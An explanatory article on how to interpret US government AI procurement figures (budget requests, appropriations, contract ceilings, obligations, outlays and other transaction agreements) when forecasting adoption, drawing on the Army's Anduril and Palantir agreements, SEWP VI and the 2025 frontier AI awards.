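# How to read government AI procurement figures when forecasting state adoption

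## What each figure in a government purchase counts

Governments buy artificial intelligence much as they buy trucks or office software. A legislature provides money, an agency signs a contract, a company delivers and the agency pays. Officials, companies and journalists publish sums of money during this process, and several very different sums can all be accurate for the same purchase. A published sum may be the most the agency can ever order, the money it has legally committed, the money it asked the legislature for, or the money it has paid. Forecasters often treat these sums as a measure of how far a state has adopted AI, but none of them counts the people who use the system. State adoption means that government bodies regularly use AI in their work, which does not always happen after they buy a system or announce the purchase.

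In March 2026, for example, the US Army awarded the defence technology company Anduril a contract for software, hardware and computing worth up to $20 billion. The U.S. Army (2026) described that sum as the "maximum potential value, not an obligated amount". The contract has a five-year base period, with an option for the Army to continue placing orders for another five years. It also combines more than 120 procurement actions that the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025) used to manage separately, so part of whatever the Army orders will probably replace purchases it was already making.

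The choice of figure also changes the trend. Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, compared US federal AI contracts from the five years to August 2022 with new ones from the following year. The money committed under them rose from $261 million to $675 million, a factor of 2.6, while their potential value rose from $355 million to $4.561 billion, a factor of nearly 13. Most of the increase in potential value comes from 226 contracts with a maximum of $15 million each and 25 with a maximum of $30 million each. Together these account for about $4.1 billion of the $4.561 billion, and agencies had not yet committed any money under them. Larson and colleagues took potential value as a sign of future demand, which seems fair. They also interpreted the jump as a shift from experimentation to implementation, but contracts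 with no money committed are weak evidence of that.

### From request to appropriation

Suppose a Department of Defense agency with 10,000 staff wants an AI system that searches maintenance records and drafts reports from them. The agency asks for $30 million for the first year.

That request is already old when the public sees it. The department's budgeting cycle typically begins more than two years before the year in which it expects to use the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the process. Fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, 2026, so planning for it would have begun before October 2024, and the request may still reflect assumptions about AI from that time. The President then sends Congress a budget that combines all the agencies' requests but does not itself allow anyone to spend money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *A Glossary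 of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), describes this budget as the administration's proposed plan and the starting point for congressional action.

Two kinds of law follow, and news reports often conflate them. An authorization act, such as the annual National Defense Authorization Act, creates or continues programmes and sets their terms. According to the glossary *Key Terms Related to Defense Spending*, it also "authorizes the enactment of appropriations", meaning that it allows for funding but usually provides none. An appropriation is a law that allows an agency to commit money for a purpose within a set period. No money may leave the Treasury without one, a rule that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on appropriations traces to Article I of the Constitution. If Congress authorized the full $30 million in the invented case but appropriated only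 $18 million, a story about a $30 million AI programme would be accurate, but the agency would not have $12 million of that money.

Congress is supposed to pass regular appropriations before the fiscal year starts on October 1. When it does not, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies until the regular appropriations are ready. GAO has reported that these laws limit what the military services can spend and acquire. They generally rule out new programmes, and a first AI purchase is often a new programme. For fiscal year 2025 Congress passed no regular defence appropriation. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 Defense Appropriations* (2025) lists two short continuing resolutions followed by one for the full year.

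### The contract and its ceiling

With $18 million available, the decision passes to a contracting officer, the official with authority to sign for the government. The form of contract determines how much of the announced value is firm.

In a standard contract with options, the government buys a base period of work and keeps the right, called an option, to buy further periods or quantities on terms already agreed. The government alone decides whether to use an option. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 17.2* (2026), part of the rulebook for most US federal purchases, the contracting officer must determine before using an option, among other things, that funds are available, that the option meets an existing need and is the most advantageous way to meet it, and that the company's performance has been acceptable. The base and option periods of a service contract normally add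 up to no more than five years, but information technology is exempt, so an AI contract can run longer. The potential award value is what the contract would be worth if the government used every option and placed every permitted order.

An indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract suits a government that knows what kind of thing it needs but not how much or when. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul* text on contract types requires the contract to include a minimum and a maximum. The minimum guarantee is the amount the government must order. It has to be more than nominal, so that the contract binds both sides, and it should not exceed what the government is fairly certain to order. The maximum, or ceiling, is the most the agency may spend under the contract. Officials may base it on market research, trends in recent contracts, a survey of likely users or "any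 other rational basis". The minimum is therefore a cautious estimate, while the ceiling, which is the figure newspapers usually report, is a generous one.

Between the two numbers, the government commits money only by placing orders. A task order is a single purchase of services under the contract (the regulation's term for a purchase of goods is "delivery order"). Each order must state the work, the schedule and the appropriation that will pay for it, and its value must fit under the ceiling.

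An IDIQ contract is one kind of contract vehicle, an agreement that sets terms and prices in advance for later orders. Some vehicles serve many agencies. The Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for Defense Department buyers, lists several government-wide vehicles that are each run by one agency. A blanket purchase agreement is a simpler vehicle, like a charge account with chosen suppliers, and it too commits the agency to nothing until it places an order. An other transaction agreement, or OTA, is a US agreement that falls outside the standard procurement rules and is used mostly for research and prototypes.

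The wording of these rules is still changing. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that virtually all federal agencies have adopted the rewritten text as an interim measure, but the formal rules on contract types and options were still proposals in September 2026.

The invented agency signs an IDIQ contract with a single company. The contract allows orders of up to $20 million in the base year and in each of four option years, for a ceiling of $100 million. The minimum guarantee is $500,000. Because there is only one company and the ceiling counts every option, the ceiling equals the potential award value, and the company announces a $100 million contract.

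A standard contract for the same system, with a $20 million base year and four options of $20 million each, would have the same headline figure, but its firm part would be $20 million instead of $500,000. The agency could not have committed that $20 million, because federal law forbids it to commit more than Congress has provided, and it has only $18 million. That limit does not apply to a contract's ceiling. When the agency uses an option on its IDIQ contract, it gains another year to place orders but does not have to order $20 million worth.

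### Obligation, payment and lost money

GAO defines an obligation as "a definite commitment that creates a legal liability of the government" to pay for goods and services. It is the first figure in the sequence that the agency is bound to pay to a particular company. Here the contracting officer places one task order for 2,000 user accounts, with installation and a year of support, and the agency obligates $5 million.

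An agency can also cancel or reduce an earlier obligation, which is called a deobligation. The *Federal Spending Guide* on USAspending, the government's spending website, gives errors and a lower price than expected as typical reasons. If the invented agency finds that it needs only 1,500 accounts, it might cut the order to $4 million. As long as the appropriation is still open, the agency can then put the freed $1 million into another purchase that the same appropriation allows, whether or not that purchase includes AI.

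A small obligation early in a contract is not always a bad sign. For most defence procurement, Congress approves the whole cost of a usable item in a single year, even if the work takes many years. Research programmes more often use incremental funding, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on procurement describes as dividing the cost into annual portions. A three-year AI development project may therefore show only a third of its cost in the first year, even though everyone involved intends to finish it. A fully funded purchase instead shows a large obligation up front, followed by years of payments.

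An outlay is money actually paid. Nine months into the order, the company has billed for part of the work and the agency has paid $3 million. Outlays normally follow delivery, but GAO's glossary also lists advance payments, which an agency makes before it receives the goods or services. Agencies often pay for software subscriptions this way, so an outlay does not prove that anyone has the product yet.

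Defence agencies generally have one year to commit money appropriated for operations, two years for research and, in most cases, three years for procurement. After that, an agency can't make new commitments from the appropriation, but it can still pay for existing ones for another five years. The account then closes and any remaining money returns to the Treasury (GAO, *Canceled DOD Appropriations*, 2002). A three-year procurement appropriation for fiscal year 2027 would let an agency sign orders until September 30, 2029 and pay for them until September 30, 2034, about ten years after planning began.

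Relatively little money drops out at this stage. GAO examined 258 accounts funded by the main appropriations law for fiscal year 2023 and found that, at the end of September 2025, 156 of them still held money that agencies could commit in 2026 or later. That money came to about $20.9 billion, or 2 percent. An earlier GAO study covered appropriations that agencies lost altogether between fiscal years 2009 and 2019. The Department of Defense lost nearly $128 billion, or 1.8 percent, according to the trade publication Inside Defense, and the Agriculture Department lost 4.2 percent.

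These rates help explain the gap between announcements and spending. Once Congress has appropriated money, agencies spend nearly all of it on something. When a $100 million AI contract produces $5 million of obligations, most of the other $95 million was room for orders, for which Congress never appropriated money. However, the rates cover whole departments, so they would not change if a single AI programme lost its entire budget to a more urgent need in the same account.

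### Delivery and use

Public financial records contain little about what happens after the order. The company opens the 2,000 accounts, which counts as delivery. But the agency still has to clear the software for its networks, connect it to the maintenance records and train people, and no appropriation law sets a date for any of that. Managers and staff then determine whether the system becomes part of the work. In the invented agency, 1,100 people log in at least once and 400 use the system every week. A press release could report either number as "users", but only the 400 comes close to measuring adoption.

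On the same day, nine months into the order, all of the following headlines would be true.

| Figure | Who decides | Invented purchase | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget request | Agency and President | $30 million | "Agency seeks $30 million for AI" |
| Authorization | Congress | $30 million | "Congress backs $30 million AI programme" |
| Appropriation | Congress | $18 million | "Agency gets $18 million for AI" |
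| Ceiling and potential award value | Contracting officer | $100 million | "Company wins $100 million AI contract" |
| Base-year limit | Contracting officer | $20 million | "AI deal worth up to $20 million in first year" |
| Minimum guarantee | Contracting officer | $500,000 | Rarely makes a headline |
| Obligation | Contracting officer, by placing an order | $5 million | "Agency commits $5 million to AI" |
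| Outlay | Agency, on the company's bill | $3 million | "Agency has paid $3 million for AI" |
| Delivery | Company and agency | 2,000 accounts | "AI system reaches 2,000 staff" |
| Regular use | Managers and staff | 400 weekly users | "400 staff use AI every week" |

### Matching the figure to the forecast

A forecaster may use these figures to predict spending, capability in service or regular use. These can diverge, and the best evidence for one may be nearly useless for predicting another.

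Outlays are the actual spending, but they come late. Obligations come earlier and are binding, so they are the better guide to payments over the next year or two. The appropriation sets an upper limit on new commitments from that source. Dividing the contract ceiling by the length of the contract can greatly overstate annual spending. In the invented case, it gives $20 million a year, four times what the agency obligated and almost seven times what it had paid after nine months.

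Capability in service means the government has a working system its people could use. The closest measures are counts of items delivered and accepted, such as accounts opened or vehicles fitted with the software. Obligations are weaker evidence of it, because a research contract can use its full budget and produce a prototype that never enters service.

State adoption means regular use, which spending figures can overstate or understate. The invented agency has paid for 2,000 accounts but has 400 weekly users, or 4 percent of its staff. Another agency might have no AI contract but thousands of people using AI features in office software it already rents. Counts of active users are the closest measure of adoption, provided they come with a definition of how often a person must use the system to count as active.

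The most useful sign of regular use in contract records is probably a repeat purchase, either an option taken up or a second order after the first has run out. The contracting officer may use an option only after determining that the need still exists and that the company has performed acceptably, and by then staff have had time to try the product. The sign is imperfect, because 400 satisfied people out of 10,000 could be enough to justify a repeat purchase.

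## Contract announcements and ceilings

Most large US defence purchases first become public in a list of new contracts that the Department of Defense publishes at 5 p.m. every business day. The department's website, now under the Department of War name, gives the threshold as $7.5 million, but the regulation behind the list, *Announcement of contract awards*, puts it at $9 million. Purchases below the threshold don't have to appear, so the list probably omits many software orders.

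The regulation also requires an agency that signs an IDIQ contract above the threshold to report the contract's estimated value once. The agency doesn't report individual orders until their total passes that estimate. This avoids announcing the same work twice, but after a $20 billion contract is listed, agencies can place billions of dollars of orders under it without another entry. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the department's networks, has its own rule, *Synopsis of Contract Awards*, which exempts orders of any size from public announcement. Adding up the daily list therefore mixes firm purchases with permission to buy later.

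### The Anduril announcement, phrase by phrase

The Army's contract with Anduril appeared on the list on March 13, 2026. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with security clearances, reprints the list as *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. The Anduril entry is only three sentences long.

The words "firm-fixed-price contract" mean that the Army pays a fixed price for each order, but the contract's total is not fixed. Fortune (2026) explains that the Army locks in what it will pay and Anduril absorbs any extra cost. Buyers tend to use such prices when they understand the requirements and costs well, so the phrase suggests that the Army expects to buy mostly finished products.

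The entry then gives "a cumulative total of $20,000,000,000". This is the ceiling, although the entry doesn't use the words "ceiling", "maximum" or "up to". The wording probably comes from the regulation, which requires agencies to submit the "total cumulative face value of the contract" for each announcement. The official award notice, copied in HigherGov's *Anduril Enterprise Contract (EC)* (2026), describes the contract as "valued at" $20 billion. A reporter working quickly from either text could easily write that Anduril had won $20 billion.

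According to the entry, the purpose is to "consolidate current and future commercial solutions", including Lattice, Anduril's software for combining data from many sensors. The word "current" means that the ceiling must also cover purchases the government was already making.

The announcement's sentence on money reads, "Work locations and funding will be determined with each order". This is standard Army wording for a contract vehicle, and the same sentence appears in a 2026 entry for $45 million of building repairs in New York State. The Army committed no money when it signed. The federal contract record, copied in HigherGov's *W9128Z26DA001*, showed $0 obligated and 0% of the ceiling used on the day of the announcement.

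The "estimated completion date of March 12, 2036" gives a term of ten years. The last five years depend on an option, which the award notice and the Army's press release both mention but the entry omits. The entry also omits the minimum guarantee.

The contract number, W9128Z-26-D-A001, is useful when the announcement's wording is vague. The first block identifies the contracting office, and "26" is the fiscal year. "D" marks an indefinite-delivery contract. An order has an "F" in that position, and an ordinary contract has a "C". If the number has a "D", a very large sum is nearly always a ceiling.

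### The first orders

The following Monday, Anduril announced the first task order, worth $87 million. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, an Army-led counter-drone task force, had chosen Lattice as its command software. Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, told reporters that people had been congratulating the company on making $20 billion. Breaking Defense's *Army awards Anduril counter-drone task order* quotes his reply, "There's no money attached to it, this is just a contract vehicle".

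The $87 million is 0.4% of the ceiling. The share of ceiling used (obligations to date divided by the ceiling) makes sense only alongside the share of the term that has passed, which here was three days out of ten years. Even the 0.4% assumes that the Army obligated the whole order at once, which agencies don't always do. In May 2026, the Army placed a later order worth $4.8 million under the same contract, for integration work for the same task force. HigherGov's *W9128Z26DA001-W912CH26FA104* (2026) shows $2.1 million obligated. That order would also have been too small for the daily list.

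The Army's $20 billion contract does not cover all of the government's business with Anduril either. In April 2026, a month after the Army signed it, U.S. Special Operations Command placed an $85.8 million order with Anduril under a 2022 contract vehicle and obligated the full amount, according to HigherGov's *H9240222D0001-H9240226FE027* (2026). That order is almost the same size as the March order that made headlines, and a forecaster tracking only the Army contract would have missed it.

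In October, Lawrence (2026) reported another large figure in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*. The contract extends the Army's new command network to I Corps, which commands four divisions. Its base period is worth $162.8 million, or 9% of the $1.8 billion headline figure. Lawrence does not say whether the $1.8 billion counts against the $20 billion ceiling. If it does, adding the two figures would double-count the $1.8 billion.

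### New demand or old spending

The Army had signed a similar agreement a few months earlier with Palantir, a data-analysis and AI software company. The U.S. Army (2025) capped it at $10 billion over up to ten years and, as with Anduril, said the figure was not a commitment. The agreement replaced 75 contracts, made up of 15 prime contracts that the Army held directly and 60 that it described as "related". Like the Anduril contract, it has a five-year base and a single five-year option, as Nextgov's *Army, Anduril enter into new $20B enterprise agreement* notes.

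The announcements don't show how much of the $30 billion is new, because they give the number of old contracts that went into each agreement but not what the government was spending under them. If agencies were already buying $800 million a year of Anduril's products (an invented figure) and kept buying at that rate entirely through the new contract, they would place $8 billion of orders over ten years and use 40% of the ceiling without any growth.

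Some of the movement is deliberate. DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril $20B contract with an eye toward counter-drone capabilities* quotes Steckman as saying there would be "a push to centralize other DOD and federal spend" on the contract. Its discounts grow with the amount that agencies order each year, so agencies have a reason to move existing purchases onto it. Similarly, in March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Army handle future contracting with Palantir, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. The Army's Palantir obligations may therefore rise because other parts of the department have stopped signing their own contracts.

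The Army expects the Palantir agreement to remove the fees that resellers charged. Some of the 60 related contracts were probably with resellers, and federal records may list that spending under the resellers' names. If so, Palantir's recorded total would jump when the Army starts buying directly, even if the Army pays less for the same software.

There is also evidence of real growth. The department has asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion in fiscal year 2027 to widen access to Maven, the Palantir system that analyses battlefield data and identifies targets. I suspect both agreements combine substantial new spending with substantial existing spending moved from older contracts, but a forecaster can check by adding up all obligations to the company, under every contract vehicle and through every reseller, for the years before and after the contracts were merged. Counting contracts would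 be misleading, because the Army says it has replaced 118 contracts with 14, and nobody thinks its use of software fell by the same 88%.

### Counting one ceiling many times

The value of a contract vehicle with many winners is easy to overstate. The largest example is SEWP (Solutions for Enterprise-Wide Procurement), which NASA runs so that federal agencies can buy commercial technology quickly. For the sixth version, SEWP VI, NASA set an ordering period from November 1, 2026 to October 31, 2036 and a maximum of $20 billion for each contract. ClearanceJobs reported 2,115 awards to about 1,490 companies. Multiplying the number of awards by the maximum gives $42.3 trillion, far more than the government intends to spend.

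Press figures for SEWP VI differ. Washington Technology's *NASA names 2,100 winners for SEWP VI* (2026) gives a ceiling of $60 billion, while Bloomberg Government's *E-Logic Loses Challenge to NASA's $20 Billion IT Procurement* (2026) gives $20 billion. The larger figure may come from counting $20 billion for each of the three award categories.

Orders under the previous version are a better guide than any of these. GovWin's *Historical Analysis of NASA's $60B SEWP Evolution* describes a $20 billion ceiling for SEWP V, but NASA puts its total value to date at $88 billion. The limit presumably applied to each of the 212 contracts separately. Agencies obligated $12 billion through SEWP V in fiscal year 2025 alone, and at that rate SEWP VI would pass $60 billion in five years. So a ceiling reported in the news can be too low as well as too high. SEWP also covers hardware, cloud services and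 ordinary software, so even a correct total would reveal little about AI.

SHIELD, a ten-year contract vehicle for the planned US missile shield known as Golden Dome, has one ceiling for all its contractors. More than 2,400 companies share the $151 billion ceiling, according to Forecast International's *Pentagon Mobilizes Industrial Base for "Golden Dome" Missile Shield* (2026), and AI is one of many kinds of work that agencies can order. An even split would give each company about $63 million over the decade. When the first winners were announced, Defence Blog's *U.S. selects over 1,000 firms for SHIELD program* reported that the Missile Defense Agency had obligated no money under the base award. IBM (2026) accurately quoted the full $151 billion when it announced its own selection, but a spreadsheet built from company press releases would count the same $151 billion again for every winner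 that quoted it.

Official lists occasionally label shared ceilings. The Air Force Research Laboratory's list of active contracts, AFRL (2025), has a column heading that marks the totals of multiple-award contracts as shared ceilings. Where there is no such label, the safest check is whether several consecutive contract numbers have the same value.

Agencies can also hold several contract vehicles for the same need. In May 2026, two months after the drone-defence task force chose Lattice, it signed a separate three-year IDIQ contract for counter-drone operations with a $500 million ceiling, according to *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract* (Scher, 2026). Each order goes under only one vehicle, so the two ceilings together don't show that the task force plans to buy more.

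### Tiny minimum guarantees

The sum obligated at award often appears in the last lines of an entry and can be surprisingly small. These examples all come from one daily list from late June 2026, which ClearanceJobs reprinted.

| Purchase | Largest sum in the entry | Obligated at award |
|---|---|---|
| Option for ship electronic-warfare systems, Northrop Grumman | $312.3 million | $312.3 million |
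| Four underwater training targets, Saab | $23.2 million | $23.2 million |
| Support for radio-frequency countermeasures, L3Harris | $614.0 million | $40.7 million |
| Engineering design in the Pacific, HDR AECOM | $100 million | $10,000 |
| Air Force roofing, 23 companies | $450 million | $23,000 |
| Parts repair for the KC-46 aircraft, 28 companies | $471.0 million | $14,000 |
| Support services at a Florida naval station, KTH Services | $279.5 million | $0 |

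The minimum guarantee was $1,000 for each roofing company and $500 for each KC-46 company. These small amounts are not evidence of weak demand, since the Air Force will certainly go on repairing roofs. A forecaster can't infer that an AI contract vehicle will fail from a minimum of a few thousand dollars, or that it will succeed from a ceiling of several hundred million.

A ranking of awards by the first figure in each announcement partly reflects how different offices write their announcements. The Navy's entry for the naval station contract opens with $35.0 million, the value of the base period, and gives the $279.5 million maximum with all options further down. The Army's Anduril entry gives only one figure, which covers the full ten years. If the Army had followed the Navy's form, the opening figure for the same contract would have been smaller, perhaps half as large.

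### What a ceiling does reveal

Ceilings are some evidence that an agency intends to use a contract, because officials can't simply pick a figure and sign. The procurement rules as they stood in 2024, which CustomsMobile reproduces, barred an IDIQ contract with a single company above an estimated $100 million, options included, unless an exception applied. A senior official has to justify a large contract, and agencies would not usually go to that effort for something they never meant to use.

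The justification is less informative about the ceiling. According to HigherGov's record, the Army chose Anduril because it believed only one company could provide the product. The Army could have given the same reason if it had expected to spend $5 billion. Limits on signing authority can also determine a ceiling. Larson and colleagues found 226 awards of up to $15 million each in their AI contract data, and suspected that officials had set them at the most they had authority to sign. That seems much more likely than 226 separate estimates of need all coming to the same amount.

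I find the argument from speed more convincing. The Army says that agreeing terms and prices in advance saves weeks of negotiation, and the first Anduril order followed the contract within three days, though the two sides had surely prepared it beforehand. Once a contract is in place, an agency with money and an urgent need can buy quickly, as it might in a war. The ceiling is the most that agencies could buy before anyone had to negotiate a new contract, so it matters when forecasting the chance of a sudden surge rather than the most likely outcome.

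A raised ceiling is better evidence of adoption than the original one. On the June list, the Navy added $51.7 million to the ceiling of a contract for maintaining its VH-92A helicopters, without obligating any money. An agency has little reason to do this unless it expects its orders to pass the old limit, and by then it usually has several years of experience with the product. The increase could also come from higher prices or a longer term, so the description of the change is worth reading.

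Larson and colleagues made a broader claim in 2024, calling potential award value "representative of future appetite". The follow-up, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), added 1,743 newer contracts whose descriptions mention AI, and it allows a rough test of that claim. The dates below come from the follow-up and differ slightly from those in the 2024 study.

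| Contracts signed | Number | Obligated | Potential award value | Obligated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

The 2024 reading looks accurate at first sight. Potential value rose nearly 13-fold between the first two groups of contracts, and obligations then rose nearly 11-fold between the second and third. Someone who had dismissed the first rise because the money wasn't committed would have missed a large rise in commitments.

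But the $7.2 billion belongs to new contracts, so it does not show whether agencies ever placed an order under the 251 unfunded contracts that produced most of the 2023 jump. "Appetite" for those contracts would mean placing such orders. There is also only one case of obligations following potential value. Potential value has since grown another 20-fold, and if obligations followed again, the next group of contracts would carry about $145 billion, which I would not forecast on this evidence. A single vehicle can also change the total substantially, since Anduril's ceiling alone equals more than a fifth of the $91.8 billion.

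The share in the last column falls partly because the newest contracts have had at most two and a half years to collect orders. Denford and colleagues also point out that contracts priced order by order make up most of the potential value, which they interpret as agencies wanting room to experiment. The 2024 study reported a shift to implementation, but two years and $87 billion of potential value later, the same research team concluded that the government was still in an experimental phase. Potential value seems to have been a fair guide to the direction of spending, but a poor guide to its size and no guide to whether agencies had moved beyond trials.

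### The "Funding Palantir" memo

A ceiling gives officials permission to buy, but in August 2026 Feinberg issued something closer to an instruction. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (2026) describes a one-page memo, "Funding Palantir", in which he directed two senior officials to "fund up to $243.9M for Palantir services through March 31, 2027". He also told them to work with the military services on funding options from April 2027 to the end of 2028.

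The memo doesn't name the products or the accounts that will pay for them. Government buyers normally write down a need and then look for a supplier, but The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir* points out that here the supplier came first. The summary of Wakeman (2026) in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* describes the memo as an order to find uses for the company's software, with no mention of the justification that the rules require for buying without competition. An unnamed official told DefenseScoop that such planning directives are standard practice and that the department issues them for many companies, but declined to give examples.

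For predicting spending over the next year, I would put more weight on this memo than on the $10 billion ceiling, because it has a deadline less than eight months away and makes particular people responsible for finding the money. It is not an obligation, though. The $243.9 million is a maximum, and because a memo can't appropriate money, the funds have to come from what Congress has already provided or will provide later. If the orders go through the Army's Palantir agreement, the $243.9 million will also count toward the $10 billion, so the two should not be added.

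Feinberg wrote that Palantir's work was already helping the department and its main contractors understand delays in producing and maintaining munitions, so at least some people appear to be using it. But a repeat purchase is weaker evidence of regular use when a deputy secretary orders the spending, because it may only show that officials followed orders.

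## Other transaction agreements

The large contract vehicles above suit products that the government already knows it wants. The Department of Defense often uses an OTA instead to find out whether a new technology works. The standard procurement rules don't apply to OTAs, so officials and the company negotiate the terms from a "blank sheet of paper," according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025).

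Congress first gave this power in 1989 to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Defense Department's office for breakthrough technologies, and only for research. It later extended the power to the whole department and to prototypes and production. OTAs are meant to attract companies that avoid government work because of its intellectual property terms, the long wait for an award or the cost of a special accounting system. In exchange, the department gives up some protection. A standard contract generally lets only the department cancel and often lets it demand detailed cost data, while some OTAs let the company withdraw too.

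### From research to production

A research OTA pays for basic, applied or advanced research, preferably with commercial as well as military uses. A prototype OTA pays for a proof of concept, a model or a new military application of a commercial technology, such as adapting an existing chatbot to military work. A production OTA buys the finished product on a larger scale.

The department may use a prototype OTA only if at least one of four conditions holds:

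1. At least one nontraditional defence contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent.
2. All significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
3. Government and industry share the cost in a specified way.
4. A senior procurement official approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

Large companies can meet the first condition, because "nontraditional" refers to a company's past dealings with the department, not its size. GAO classes Microsoft as nontraditional, and Microsoft received $1.7 billion of OTA obligations from fiscal year 2021 to 2024. About 94% of all OTA money in those years went to agreements recorded as having significant nontraditional participation, but the department does not know how much of it reached the nontraditional companies.

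If the department chose the participants competitively and their prototype succeeds, it can buy production from them without another competition, through either a production OTA or a standard contract. The department can award a production OTA only in this way. A small prototype award can therefore matter more than its price suggests, since the winner may later receive a much larger order that no rival can bid for, although the department doesn't have to place that order.

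A production OTA does not prove that a product works either. The department signed a prototype OTA in 2018 for an IT system to support background checks on federal employees, and planned to deploy it fully in 2019. After several delays it signed a production OTA in 2021, and by April 2025 it had obligated $324 million. GAO had found that the programme had no reliable schedule or cost estimate. The Army's augmented-reality headset programme also reached a production OTA before the Army cut it back.

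### Consortia

The department can sign an OTA with a single company or with a consortium, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that work on a technology such as missiles or information warfare. A management organisation, typically a nonprofit, runs the consortium for a fee. It recruits members and sends them the department's requests for proposals. When the department chooses a member's project, the money passes through the management organisation, and the federal contract database may list that organisation as the vendor.

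Advanced Technology International received the most OTA money from 2021 to 2024, $15.5 billion, or about a quarter of the total. It manages several consortia and passed most of the money on to their members.

Since June 2022 the database has had fields for the member that does the work. GAO checked 2,431 consortium records from fiscal years 2023 and 2024 and found that 395, or 16%, still named the consortium's manager instead. One reason is that officials often add a project by modifying the consortium's original agreement, and the database then copies the original entry and doesn't let them add the member's name. An AI start-up that wins a project this way won't appear in a search for its name. A search for "AI" could also miss the project if the database copies the original agreement's description.

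### What happens to successful prototypes

For its audit, GAO compared the database's OTA records for fiscal years 2021 to 2024 with the department's own reports to Congress. It also followed 18 weapon programmes that had used prototype OTAs. OTA obligations grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, with most of the growth before 2022. Prototypes accounted for $56.3 billion of the $62.9 billion obligated in fiscal years 2021 to 2024.

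| Fiscal year | Prototypes through consortia | Other prototypes | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $8.1 billion | $7.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 2022 | $6.0 billion | $4.7 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2023 | $7.1 billion | $6.9 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 2024 | $7.0 billion | $9.1 billion | $2.1 billion |

The total fell by about $5 billion in 2022, but the 2021 figure includes $3.4 billion that the Army committed to its COVID-19 response. The end of that effort could explain two thirds of the drop.

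In 2024 the department put about eight times as much into prototype OTAs as into production OTAs. This doesn't show that few prototypes reach production, because the figures leave out prototypes that went into production under a standard contract. The department doesn't track those contracts systematically. Once a year it asks its contracting officials to report them by hand, and in fiscal year 2023 they reported 48. GAO found that only seven were standard production contracts and that most of the rest were OTAs. The officials in charge said they had accidentally left a field out of that year's request.

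Ten of the 18 weapon programmes had moved to standard contracts or planned to, and at least two of those ten had reached production by March 2025. Two more planned to use the follow-on right, and two planned to deliver satellites through successive prototype OTAs without a separate production stage. The last four had no settled path, including a howitzer that the Army had cancelled. GAO took the programmes from Army missile defence, Army long-range weapons and military space systems, so the proportions may not hold for AI. Officials told GAO that production OTAs suit commercial products better than complex new weapons, and some of the largest production OTAs have paid for software.

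Still, a successful prototype can disappear from the OTA data when production moves to a standard contract. The Army signed three prototype OTAs in 2018 and 2019 for a ground-based air defence weapon and put the first vehicles into service in 2021. It then bought the remaining vehicles under a standard contract. Someone tracking only OTA obligations would have seen the programme's funding disappear just as the Army began buying in quantity. A fall in OTA spending on AI is therefore not evidence of failure until someone has checked whether standard contracts replaced it.

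The Department of Defense's daily contract list can help with that search. *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) includes a Navy contract worth up to $96.1 million with the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, for wireless networks for civilian mariners. The Navy held no competition, citing the exception for production that follows an "other transaction" prototype. A search for similar wording would find some of the successes missing from the OTA totals, but not those that went through a new competition.

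### The four frontier AI awards

The same day's list included an OTA with OpenAI, with an announced value of $200 million. OpenAI was to build prototypes of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) for combat and office work by July 2026. The department obligated $1,999,998 at signing, or 1% of the announced value.

Four weeks later, the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) added three agreements on the same terms with Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which signed all four agreements, identified AIQ Phase as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its own announcement. CDAO also wrote that each award had "a $200M ceiling", but the daily list doesn't use the word "ceiling". The agreement numbers also distinguish all four from ordinary contracts, with a "9" where an ordinary contract has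 a "C".

Only a small part of OpenAI's $200 million award was guaranteed, but some reporters thought the award was firmer than that. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* reported the guaranteed amount, yet contrasted the award with other big technology contracts, which spread a huge headline sum over many years and guarantee just as small a part of it. The contrast was tempting because a company with 13 months to do $200 million of work would need the money soon.

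The public records of the four awards look like this:

| Company | Announced ceiling | Obligated | Potential value in the database | End date in the database | Record as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200 million | $1,999,999 | $1,999,999 | June 15, 2027 | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 | July 14, 2027 | October 2025 |
| Google | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 | July 14, 2027 | October 2025 |
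| xAI (as AIQ Phase) | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 | July 2027 | October 2025 |

The announced potential values of the awards are 100 times those in the database. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* lists OpenAI's award as 100% funded, with a potential value of about $2 million. That is 1% of the announced $200 million ceiling, with half of the two-year term gone. The four awards add up to $8 million in the database and $800 million in the press releases, but neither total is a forecast. Officials seem to have recorded only the money they had already committed, so the database figure leaves out their permission to spend more.

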